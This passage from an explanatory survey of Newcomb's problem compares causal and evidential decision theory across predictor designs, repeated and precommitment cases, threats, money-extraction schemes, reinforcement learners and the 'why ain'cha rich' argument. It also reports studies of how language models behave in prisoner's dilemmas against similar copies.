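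Neal also works through intermediate cases, in which a participant knows her category but not how its members tend to choose. Her own choice is a small sample from the category, so it is evidence of how the predictor treats that category. If the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7 and there are two categories of equal size, she should still put the chance of a correct prediction at 0.7, provided she has no other reason to tell them apart. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, the figure is about 0.72 for someone in the larger and 0.63 for someone in the smaller. Private facts that the predictor has never recorded can lower it further. In one example, a participant with a trait that only a fifth of people share should put it at 0.56.

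Neal counts such departures as violations of his conditions when they are large. But the theories can still conflict when the conditions are violated. They conflict as long as the average of the accuracies for one-boxing and two-boxing is above 0.5005, which it is in every example Neal tabulates. In his most lopsided case, the participant should think the prediction 76.9% likely to be correct if she takes one box and only 28.7% likely if she takes both. EDT then values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at $714,000. Her private knowledge therefore reduces the stakes for EDT from $399,000 to $55,000, but the theories still disagree.

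These are still very simple people, with one or two relevant facts about themselves. A real participant might have leaned towards two boxes for ten minutes, or hit on an argument that she believes nobody else has thought of. Neal regards this kind of knowledge as the biggest threat to his scheme. The builder can reduce the threat by keeping the categories secret or making them narrow, so that a trait she considers unusual may be common in her group. Neal acknowledges that whether this would be enough is an empirical question. He needs only an easily imagined case with nothing fantastic in it, and his scheme provides one.

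### One prediction for everybody

A still simpler predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. In Neal's "impersonal Newcomb problem", the predictor finds out which choice is more common in a population, say the adults of Toronto. It puts the million in every participant's box if most people there would take one box, and in nobody's if most would take two. Participants learn that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice.

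Suppose that a participant starts with even odds and regards herself as a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, the probability that two-boxers are the majority is 0.8. For EDT, the case is therefore equivalent to the standard problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time. EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both.

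In Toronto, a one-boxer can't get rich while her two-boxing neighbour stays poor. If the boxes are full, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If they are empty, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. Neal thinks this makes it easier to see that two-boxing is right. A defender of EDT can reply by pooling many cities, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers do better in every city. The participant doesn't know which kind of city she lives in, so EDT uses the pooled figures, while CDT compares her with her neighbours. The example doesn't end the dispute, but it helps CDT because one-boxers can see that their two-boxing neighbours did better.

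Neal argues that prisoner's dilemmas resemble this problem more than the standard one. He imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who can each send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for themselves. Sue may be a fair model of Alice, but she is an equally fair model of any other embezzler of that type, so her choice is evidence about a population they both belong to, not a prediction about Alice in particular. He agrees with Ahmed that the theories conflict here, but thinks Alice should keep the $1,000.

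The more Alice already knows about people like herself, the less evidence her own choice adds. Neal treats her prior knowledge as equivalent to having seen some number of earlier cases, half of them cooperative. His formula gives stakes for EDT of about $332,000 if she has seen two cases, $47,000 if she has seen 20 and $9,000 if she has seen 100. At around 1,000 cases the stakes reach zero, and EDT no longer recommends cooperating. So experience of such dilemmas tends to remove the disagreement between the theories, at least for people who learn what others in their position usually do.

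Neal reaches the same verdict about large elections, where staying at home corresponds to two-boxing. He relies on the assumptions philosophers usually make, and acknowledges that these rule out most people's actual motives for voting. Alice's arithmetic is also a reason for caution about calling elections Newcomb cases. A voter who has seen the turnout at earlier elections already has a lot of evidence about people like herself, though this year's turnout may still be uncertain.

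### Does a realistic predictor favour two boxes?

Neal's main argument for two-boxing starts from the Smoking Lesion. He changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The lesion must then work by affecting how people make decisions, and the agent can't tell beforehand whether she has it by noticing an urge to smoke. EDT seems to advise her not to smoke. Neal thinks she should smoke, as in the original story, because her choice cannot affect the lesion, which is the common cause of smoking and cancer.

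Neal then says that a predictor who uses categories creates the same structure with messier causes. In a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and family history, for example, the predictor might use church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. He thinks that if a participant knew exactly which influences linked her choice to the prediction, it would be clear that she should take both boxes, whatever those influences were. He concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

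The philosopher John Pollock had made a similar argument about a predictor who relies on a gene. He reasoned that after a genetic test, a participant should take both boxes whichever variant she has, so she should also take both without the test. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box only before it. Anyone who assumes that this difference is irrelevant is assuming that EDT is false.

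Ahmed's reply seems correct. Arguing that two boxes are better on every possible causal story is still dominance reasoning, with causal stories in place of full and empty boxes. Neal has a better point, about psychology. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, though they would defect if they learned it, whatever it was. They called this "quasi-magical thinking", and Neal suspects that a similar effect explains much one-boxing. That may be true, but a consistent follower of EDT would also cooperate while her choice was evidence of the other player's, and defect once she knew what the other player had chosen. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that anyone is confused.

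### When the predictor runs a copy

Many people find one-boxing most tempting when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that a predictor that relies on categories can't reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999. A stray memory or a broken pencil might change what some participants do. To foresee that, the predictor would have to scan a participant's brain and simulate both her thoughts and the room she is in. This is far beyond current technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Whether a good enough copy is possible depends on how much fine detail matters to thinking, which nobody knows.

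Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works in the way a mind works is a mind, whatever it is made of. On this view the simulated participant is conscious, and her thoughts are just like those of the real one. A participant who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds, CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

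0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

EDT also recommends one box, so the theories agree. CDT would recommend one box even at much lower than even odds, as long as the participant puts the chance that she is the simulation above 1 in 1,001.

The argument requires the simulation to want the real participant to get the money. If she cared only about herself, she could ignore the possibility of being a simulation, because in that case her choice wouldn't affect her, and CDT would again recommend taking two boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can't be sure she isn't the real participant. He also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. A participant then does best by randomising, with about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking both boxes, which gives an expected gain of eight cents.

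This makes Newcomb's problem harder to use against CDT. The intuition in favour of one-boxing may fade if the predictor is realistic, and CDT may also recommend one-boxing if the predictor is nearly perfect. Someone building the problem could try to avoid this by choosing people who are easy to predict without a simulation, such as philosophers who have published their views on it. But like Cassandra's contestant, they would know what the predictor had read, so their choice would no longer be evidence about the box.

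Neither half of the dilemma is conclusive. At accuracies between 0.7 and 0.94, EDT still puts the stakes at several hundred thousand dollars, and its followers will not give up that money just because the predictor turns out to use library records. The argument about simulations depends on functionalism and on the claim that a very accurate model of a person must have experiences like hers. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be anything from a mental picture to notes on scratch paper, and they compare the agent and the model to two calculators that may differ in design but give the same answers. Such a model might predict a simple agent perfectly without being able to wonder whether it was the agent. For human beings, though, Neal's claim is plausible, and it weakens any argument that relies on a nearly infallible predictor.

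### A building full of predictors

In the short play *Newcomb University*, Elga (2020) imagines that all these problems have been solved and predictors are ordinary fixtures. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, works in a building with wall outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it gives them a shock if they do and a slightly worse one if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasing melody if they touch it after all. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey sticks his finger in every outlet he passes. Nobody has ever heard the melody. Causey gets a shock every time, while children, cats and first-year students mostly walk past unharmed.

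The second scene is embarrassing for EDT instead. Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, works under a device that predicted last week whether she would give her visitor an electric shock today. If it predicted that she would not, it made sure that the visitor received twenty equally painful shocks last week. Evidentia wants the visitor to suffer as few shocks as possible in total, so she gets out a stun gun. By the formula for Newcomb's problem, EDT would recommend firing whenever the device was more than 52.5% accurate. The visitor remembers whether last week's shocks happened and tries to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears. If she knew the answer, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that.

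The visitor decides that both professors are mad. Elga points out that they face the same problem apart from surface details, and that hardly any decision theorist holds a view that implies both choose wrongly. He thinks these details distort people's intuitions in at least one of the scenes. For instance, readers may half suspect that the outlets are ordinary outlets, and if Causey took that suspicion seriously enough, CDT would imply that he shouldn't touch them. A defender of either theory therefore has to explain why the opposite choice looks so sensible in one of the scenes.

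In such a building the dispute would matter in practice, because Causey is in pain all day and Evidentia's visitors aren't safe. Yet the professors could work there for years, agree about every shock anyone received, and still disagree about which of them was irrational. Causey can say that every option involved a shock and that he chose the milder one. He could also admit, without giving up CDT, that he would be better off as a different sort of person or in a different department.

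### Copies and near-copies among AI systems

Something like a Newcomb problem is most likely to be built among AI systems, because people can copy and inspect them. Neal notes that a predictor could perfectly forecast a digital participant's choice by running a duplicate in the same artificial environment. By his argument about simulations, CDT and EDT might then agree, but he leaves open whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human. The two theories would still disagree about prisoner's dilemmas between separate copies, each with its own payoff. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that interacting AI agents already commonly run on the same family of language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots. That makes correlated choices likely, but it doesn't show how often the payoffs are of the kind a Newcomb problem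 requires. It is therefore plausible that AI systems will often face Newcomb cases, but the frequency is unmeasured.

Kundu and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to EDT, a trend that Oesterheld and colleagues first found in 2025. Kundu and colleagues also gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was, with ten trials at each score. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores, and eventually not at all. The six appear to follow EDT, and in their written reasoning the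 models often treated the other player's choice as linked to their own. However, three models also cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were random noise. Some of this cooperation may therefore be a reaction to the mention of similarity rather than the result of weighing evidence.

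## Repeated cases and preparing in advance

If somebody built a Newcomb problem, the same player might face it many times. Whether this should change her choice depends on how the rounds are connected. Her choice today might influence what the predictor does tomorrow. Or the predictor might have made every forecast already, in which case the rounds are similar but don't affect one another.

### When a choice affects the next prediction

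Suppose a crude predictor assumes that the player will do whatever she did last time. Taking one box today costs her $1,000 but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in tomorrow's opaque box. CDT counts that effect like any other, so it recommends one-boxing if the chance of another round is above 0.1% and the player values tomorrow's money as much as today's.

Suppose there are ten rounds and the first opaque box is empty. A follower of CDT takes one box nine times, then both boxes in the last round, because there is no later box to fill. She ends up with $9,001,000, whereas taking both boxes every time would have earned her $10,000. EDT recommends the same choices as CDT in every round. In the last round, a follower of EDT remembers what she did in the ninth, so she already knows that the box is full, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. This predictor could build up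 an excellent record without ever producing a Newcomb case.

Real predictors usually consider more than the last choice, so a single choice affects later predictions only slightly. With the standard sums of $1,000,000 and $1,000, a slight effect is enough to justify taking one box. If taking one box today raises the chance of a full box by 0.01 percentage points in each of twenty later rounds, it adds $2,000 in expected winnings and gives up $1,000 now.

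Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, thinks repetition explains why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He treats it as a prisoner's dilemma between the player and the predictor, and uses results from game theory to conclude that the player should take both boxes in a single game but one box if the game repeats indefinitely. Nozick's description fits either situation, so one-boxers and two-boxers may be picturing different games. That may be true of some people, since most of us are used to dealing with the same people repeatedly. But many philosophers still take one box when the problem is explicitly limited to one round. The game theory is also less definite than Schmidt-Petri's summary suggests. Cooperation can be in both players' interest in an indefinite series, but if each expects the other to defect every time, each does best by defecting.

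Schwarz makes a related point about repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In his example, a player who is convinced that her opponent will copy her previous move gets $1,005 by cooperating until the second-to-last round, compared with $510 for always defecting. He concludes that she isn't playing a true repeated prisoner's dilemma, because in a true one no belief about the opponent could make cooperation the best choice.

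### When the rounds have no effect on one another

Now suppose that the predictor studied the player last week, made a separate forecast for each of a hundred rounds, and sealed all the boxes. Nothing she does can change what is in any box, so CDT recommends two-boxing every time. With a 0.9-accurate predictor, someone who always takes both boxes can expect about $10.1 million, compared with $90 million for someone who always takes one. The stakes are a hundred times higher than in a single round under both theories, $79.9 million for EDT and $100,000 for CDT, but the disagreement is the same.

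The player will notice that her opaque boxes are nearly always empty. Under CDT, this gives her no reason to switch. There is a separate dispute over whether her smaller total is evidence that she is irrational.

Experience can change what EDT recommends, though. Suppose the predictor made only one forecast, about the player's first choice, and filled all hundred boxes or none accordingly. She would learn what they all held by opening the first. From the second round on, she would learn nothing new about the boxes from her choices, and EDT would also recommend taking both boxes.

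### Binding oneself before the prediction

A follower of CDT does much better if she knows in advance that a predictor will study her. At R = 0.9, she can expect $101,000 if she goes in unprepared and $900,000 if she first binds herself to take one box. The commitment comes before the prediction and helps cause it, so under CDT the whole $799,000 difference counts as a benefit of committing, and she should be willing to pay up to that much to bind herself.

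That figure is the same as the stakes for EDT, so before the prediction the two theories agree about how much one-boxing is worth. Once the prediction is final, the commitment only stops her from taking the extra $1,000, and under CDT she should pay anything up to that amount to escape it. A follower of EDT would pay nothing for the commitment, because she will take one box anyway.

The commitment could also be cheap. For example, the player might sign a contract to give a friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She would then take one box for ordinary causal reasons and never owe the penalty. So a follower of CDT who sees a Newcomb problem coming, and is able to make a binding contract, can end up nearly as rich as a follower of EDT.

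Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same person would refuse to commit in advance to not smoking in the Smoking Lesion case, because that commitment would have no effect on the lesion. A commitment to take one box, however, makes the million more likely. They think this difference also matters when the agent later chooses, which is why FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. A causal decision theorist can accept the difference and say that it matters only before the prediction is made.

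Preparation doesn't help with predictions that someone has already made. For example, a predictor might rely entirely on a player's school reports. If the player first hears of Newcomb's problem at forty, no contract she signs can affect what her teachers wrote, so under CDT she has no reason to sign one.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this limit with a program that follows CDT and can rewrite its own decision rules. The program is about to face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Under CDT, it should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it has no reason under CDT to make this change, because doing so can no longer affect the other program, even though two identical programs will make the same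 decision about whether to change.

More generally, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a follower of CDT who could rewrite her rules would adopt ones that do well in every Newcomb case that starts after the rewrite and badly in every one that had already started. How much this matters in practice depends on how much others know about what an agent was like before she could prepare. It may matter little for people, but Soares and Fallenstein are more worried about AI systems, because anyone with a copy of a system's original code can use it to make predictions that the system's later changes cannot affect.

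### Promises

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

Once he is in the city, he should not pay under CDT, because paying gains him nothing. He should not pay under EDT either, because he already knows that he is safe and paying would indicate only that he is $1,000 poorer. If he can foresee this in the desert, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there. Taking death as zero, his prospects are worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. If he could bind himself to pay, they would be worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. So under either theory he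 should be willing to pay up to about $979,000 to make his promise binding.

CDT and EDT therefore agree about this case, but it shows again how valuable it can be for others to predict that one will do something costly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where CDT and EDT both recommend taking the $1,000 even when the million is visible in the other box. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, and it recommends paying the driver even without a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as if one had. David Gauthier similarly favoured judging whole plans instead of single acts. Defenders of CDT reply that the traveller wanted to bind himself in order to get a ride, and that this reason no longer applies in the city because he has already had the ride.

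Most people who make promises have other reasons to keep them, such as guilt, the threat of a court order, or the prospect of meeting the same people again. A traveller who would feel more than $1,000 worth of guilt should pay under CDT, and could truthfully promise to do so in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the moral overtones affect people's intuitions, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. That seems likely, and it makes intuitions about the hitchhiker weaker evidence about selfish agents than they first appear.

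### Threats

When others can predict what an agent will do, it does well if it keeps promises and badly if it gives in to threats. Soares and Fallenstein describe a wealthy trading program whose code a researcher has obtained. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the program and himself $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs $50 million less than refusing, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher sees this in the code and releases the virus.

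If the program had known that the researcher was going to get its code, CDT would have recommended that it change itself, before he did, to refuse all such demands. But if he already has the original code when the program gets a chance to change itself, changing to refuse would protect it only if he could predict the change from the old code. CDT treats his reading of the old code as independent of what the program does now, so a program that follows CDT sees no benefit in changing. Soares and Fallenstein add that the program might even spend $49 million to prevent the change, since it expects the virus to arrive anyway and would then want to be free to pay.

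They describe a different trick that works on followers of EDT. A program believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the program perfectly, asks it for $100 million. He sends the request only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the request arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. On average, a program that pays loses about $100.2 million, and one that refuses loses $600,000. A follower of EDT would therefore also want to bind herself in advance, so the need for preparation is not a weakness specific to CDT.

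Nuclear deterrence has the same structure as these cases, with far more at stake. A government wants its enemy to believe that it will retaliate against an attack. But after an attack, retaliating would kill millions of people and bring nobody back. If the government's only aim is to limit the damage, CDT and EDT both tell it to hold back, and an enemy who foresees this has less to fear. In a discussion of this problem, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out, and that a rational and good person might be unable to form such an intention.

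Kavka's later "toxin puzzle" (1983) isolates the second difficulty. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink, and you don't have to drink to keep it. Kavka doubted that you could sincerely intend to drink, since you know you will have no reason to when the time comes. If he is right, resolving to do something is often not enough to commit yourself to it, and you need a contract, a machine or a change of character.

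In the original Newcomb's problem, a commitment that turns out badly costs the player only $1,000. Carrying out a commitment to nuclear retaliation would be much worse. Suppose a country would lose 100 units in an attack and another 50 by retaliating. If the chance of attack is 10% without a commitment and 1% with an automatic system that is certain to retaliate, the system reduces the expected loss from 10 to 1.5. But if false alarms raised the total chance of nuclear war with the system to 7%, the expected loss would be 10.5, and the country would be better off without it. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so a government can't calculate the value of binding itself the way a player in Newcomb's problem can.

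Deterrence is also awkward for the argument that an agent should behave as if she had bound herself in advance. In the desert case, she would pay the driver who saved her life. After a nuclear attack, she could have to kill millions of people because a policy of retaliating had looked best beforehand.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Someone who thinks Newcomb cases are rare can accept that CDT gives bad advice in them and still see little practical reason to give it up. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, answer this with a case that another person would have a reason to create. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't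 predict.

Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. The average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

Under CDT, he should buy a box. The contents are already fixed, so he has to estimate them without treating his own choice as evidence. If the seller predicted that he would buy one of the boxes, she filled the other, and if she predicted that he would buy neither, she filled both. At least one box must therefore contain money, so the probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 0.5. Under CDT, the expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. He buys it, and as soon as he has paid, he realises that it is probably empty.

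In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT leaves with at least $1,000 and can blame the predictor for not offering more. Here he could have declined to buy a box and lost nothing. But someone might object that "an average loss of $0.25" already assumes EDT's way of calculating. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so CDT tells him to pay the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

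The problem is what he will do on Tuesday. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, even a follower of EDT would pay on Monday if she knew that she would be using CDT the next day. If the buyer could bind himself before Sunday, CDT would tell him to commit to refusing the boxes. But by Monday he would regard the prediction as fixed, and would see more value in committing to buy one of the boxes.

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which matters because a causal decision theorist might reply that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer will still expect to gain at least five cents but will lose 5.5 cents on average. People evidently find it hard to be unpredictable even when they are trying. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often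 than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

The buyer could protect himself by tossing a fair coin to choose a box. The seller could then do no better than guess, and he would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires him to do this, and permits it only if he thinks the two boxes are equally good. The seller could also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she saw one, in which case CDT would rule out tossing it.

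The buyer might instead defend his choices by comparing them to Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT want to bind themselves before the prediction and to be free afterwards. Few decision theorists think that this alone refutes CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the player loses causal influence over the box in between. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer's view changes only because Tuesday's choice is no longer in the future. This seems a fair distinction, though a committed causal theorist may say that a decision theory should respect exactly this difference between present and future choices.

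CDT could also be modified. If it had the buyer choose a whole plan on Monday, he would avoid paying the $0.20 but would still buy a box in the simpler case. A more promising change has him use several probability estimates and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. He then judges each box by an estimate on which it is probably empty, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because taking both gives him $1,000 more under every estimate. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this solution. Their scheme is therefore a strong objection to standard CDT, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is right.

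The scheme makes the rarity of Newcomb cases less reassuring in practice, because a seller can profit by arranging them. But it works only if the buyer understands the rules, trusts the seller's claims and follows CDT strictly. CDT might also advise the buyer to refuse today if that would make the seller stop coming back, because he expects to lose money on her future visits.

### What learning agents settle on

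An agent could also learn from its results without following any decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour the acts that have earned the highest rewards. Whether such a program learns to one-box depends on what the predictor predicts, even though one-boxers earn more.

In the usual problem, the predictor forecasts each act with some fixed accuracy. If that accuracy is above the threshold, one-boxing pays more on average, so the program will learn to take one box. An early experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) fits this. Standard learning programs faced a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot decides whether to make a repair, and they learned the act with the highest expected utility.

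In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied a predictor who knows a program's policy, which is the probability that it takes each act, but can't foresee which act it will take on a given occasion. They consider this more realistic for AI, since someone who has a program's code may know its probabilities without knowing its next random number. In their example, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the program gives to one-boxing. The average rewards are as follows.

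| Probability of taking one box | Reward when it takes one box | Reward when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box. But whatever its current policy, the program finds that the reward for taking both boxes is 5 higher, so it takes both more often. The opaque box is then full less often, and the rewards for both acts fall. Bell and colleagues proved that if a program of this kind keeps trying every act, estimates the rewards accurately and increasingly picks the act with the higher estimate, it can settle only on a policy whose acts are the best available given that policy. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy in this example is always taking both boxes, which yields half the reward of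 always taking one. A program that stopped experimenting early enough might stay with one-boxing, because it would no longer learn how much the other box adds.

Some learning programs never settle on a policy. In the problem Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find her. If Death can predict her policy but not how a coin will land, she does best by tossing a fair coin to choose. Bell and colleagues show that a common type of learner, which nearly always picks whichever act currently looks best, can't settle on this policy and so can't settle on any.

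Their practical example is a fleet of self-driving cars. If a car is tested by having it drive carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers won't know which days those are, and the test will show that careful driving reduces accidents. But if people learn that the whole fleet always drives carefully, they may cut in front of it, and journeys will take longer. The cars' past behaviour causes other drivers' expectations, so an engineer who followed CDT and foresaw this effect would count it as a disadvantage of careful driving. The learning program doesn't account for it because it compares the two styles of driving while other drivers' expectations stay the same.

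A program can avoid this by comparing whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such a program using infra-Bayesianism, an approach for agents that can't assign exact probabilities to everything. The program picks the policy with the highest expected value in the worst case it considers possible. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The program took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, the threshold given by the formula for the standard problem. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing $2.

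This program took one box without learning to, unlike the programs that Bell and colleagues studied. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, and say there was nothing in the problem to learn. Since neither was uncertain, the program probably succeeded more because it compared policies than because it considered the worst case. EDT would also have recommended one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, although Aryal and colleagues think it would do so for the wrong reason.

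The source of the rewards matters too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected value. The agent's choice can then depend on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, if the overseer uses CDT to calculate expected values before opening the boxes, two-boxing will get the higher score, and a program that learns from those scores will learn to take both boxes.

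## The argument that two-boxers end up poorer

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up much richer than people who take both. Many followers of EDT think this shows that CDT gives bad advice. Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers liked to taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and the argument has kept that name. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call it the best-known argument for EDT. It is also the most direct attempt to use practical results to choose between the two theories.

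Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes Ahmed and Price's version with slight changes. In outline, it goes like this:

1. In Newcomb cases, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that is foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

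Nobody disputes the first two steps, which follow from the description of the problem. The dispute is over whether a worse average return makes an option irrational. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that EDT tells people to maximise average return, so anyone who assumes that rational people do this is assuming that EDT is right.

Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. This version doesn't assume EDT, but a causal theorist can answer it by finding a better explanation.

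### Better choices or better opportunities?

The usual reply is that one-boxers had better opportunities. Wells traces it to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have left with $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could otherwise have left only with nothing. So the two-boxer took the larger sum available to her, and the one-boxer took the smaller.

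*The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) quotes Lewis's remark that the riches were "reserved for the irrational", along with an exchange from Joyce. Rachel, who took both boxes, asks Irene why she left $1,000 behind, and Irene asks in reply why Rachel isn't rich. Joyce remarks that this changes the subject, because Rachel knows why she isn't rich and Irene still hasn't answered her question.

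Schwarz imagines a dinner where he lets followers of CDT order from a five-star menu and gives followers of EDT a choice between stale bread and rotten rat meat. The followers of CDT eat better, but that obviously isn't evidence for their theory.

Wells makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at the player and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue would get $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, while Green could not have done better. If most blue-eyed players take one box and most other players take both, one-boxers will be richer on average, but only because of their eye color.

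Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains and predicts one-boxing for anyone with a certain neural feature. One-boxers tend to have the feature, so they tend to find a full box. He argues that the feature explains their wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's.

Bluecomb shows that one group can be richer than another without choosing better, but it is less clear that the one-boxers' success can be explained the same way. A player in Bluecomb knows the colour of her own eyes, so, as Wells notes, under EDT she should also take both boxes. A follower of EDT can say that the player should compare herself with people whose eyes are the same colour, among whom two-boxers are $1,000 richer. In Newcomb's problem, the player doesn't know whether she has the neural feature, and her choice is evidence about it. The dispute between the two theories is about whether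 that evidence should affect her choice.

Ahmed accepts that a player would get more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box holds, but in a passage Schwarz quotes, he says this "looks beside the point". In his view, causal theorists merely have an intuition that it matters what would have happened if the player had chosen differently, and they cling to it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such things do better. Schwarz makes the same accusation against followers of EDT, who he says merely have an intuition that it matters what an act indicates, and cling to it even though it costs them a guaranteed $1,000.

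Another objection is to the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own decision, but a hidden device would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to decide otherwise. Many philosophers say she had no opportunity to do otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who agrees with them can't use the reply from opportunity. The objection doesn't apply to causal theorists who think she did have the opportunity.

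### When followers of EDT end up poorer

If ending up richer were a sign of rationality, that would count against EDT as well as CDT. When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, both theories recommend taking both boxes, because the player can already see what they hold. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually get only $1,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing what both boxes hold, as FDT recommends, usually finds the million, but EDT implies that this richer person is irrational.

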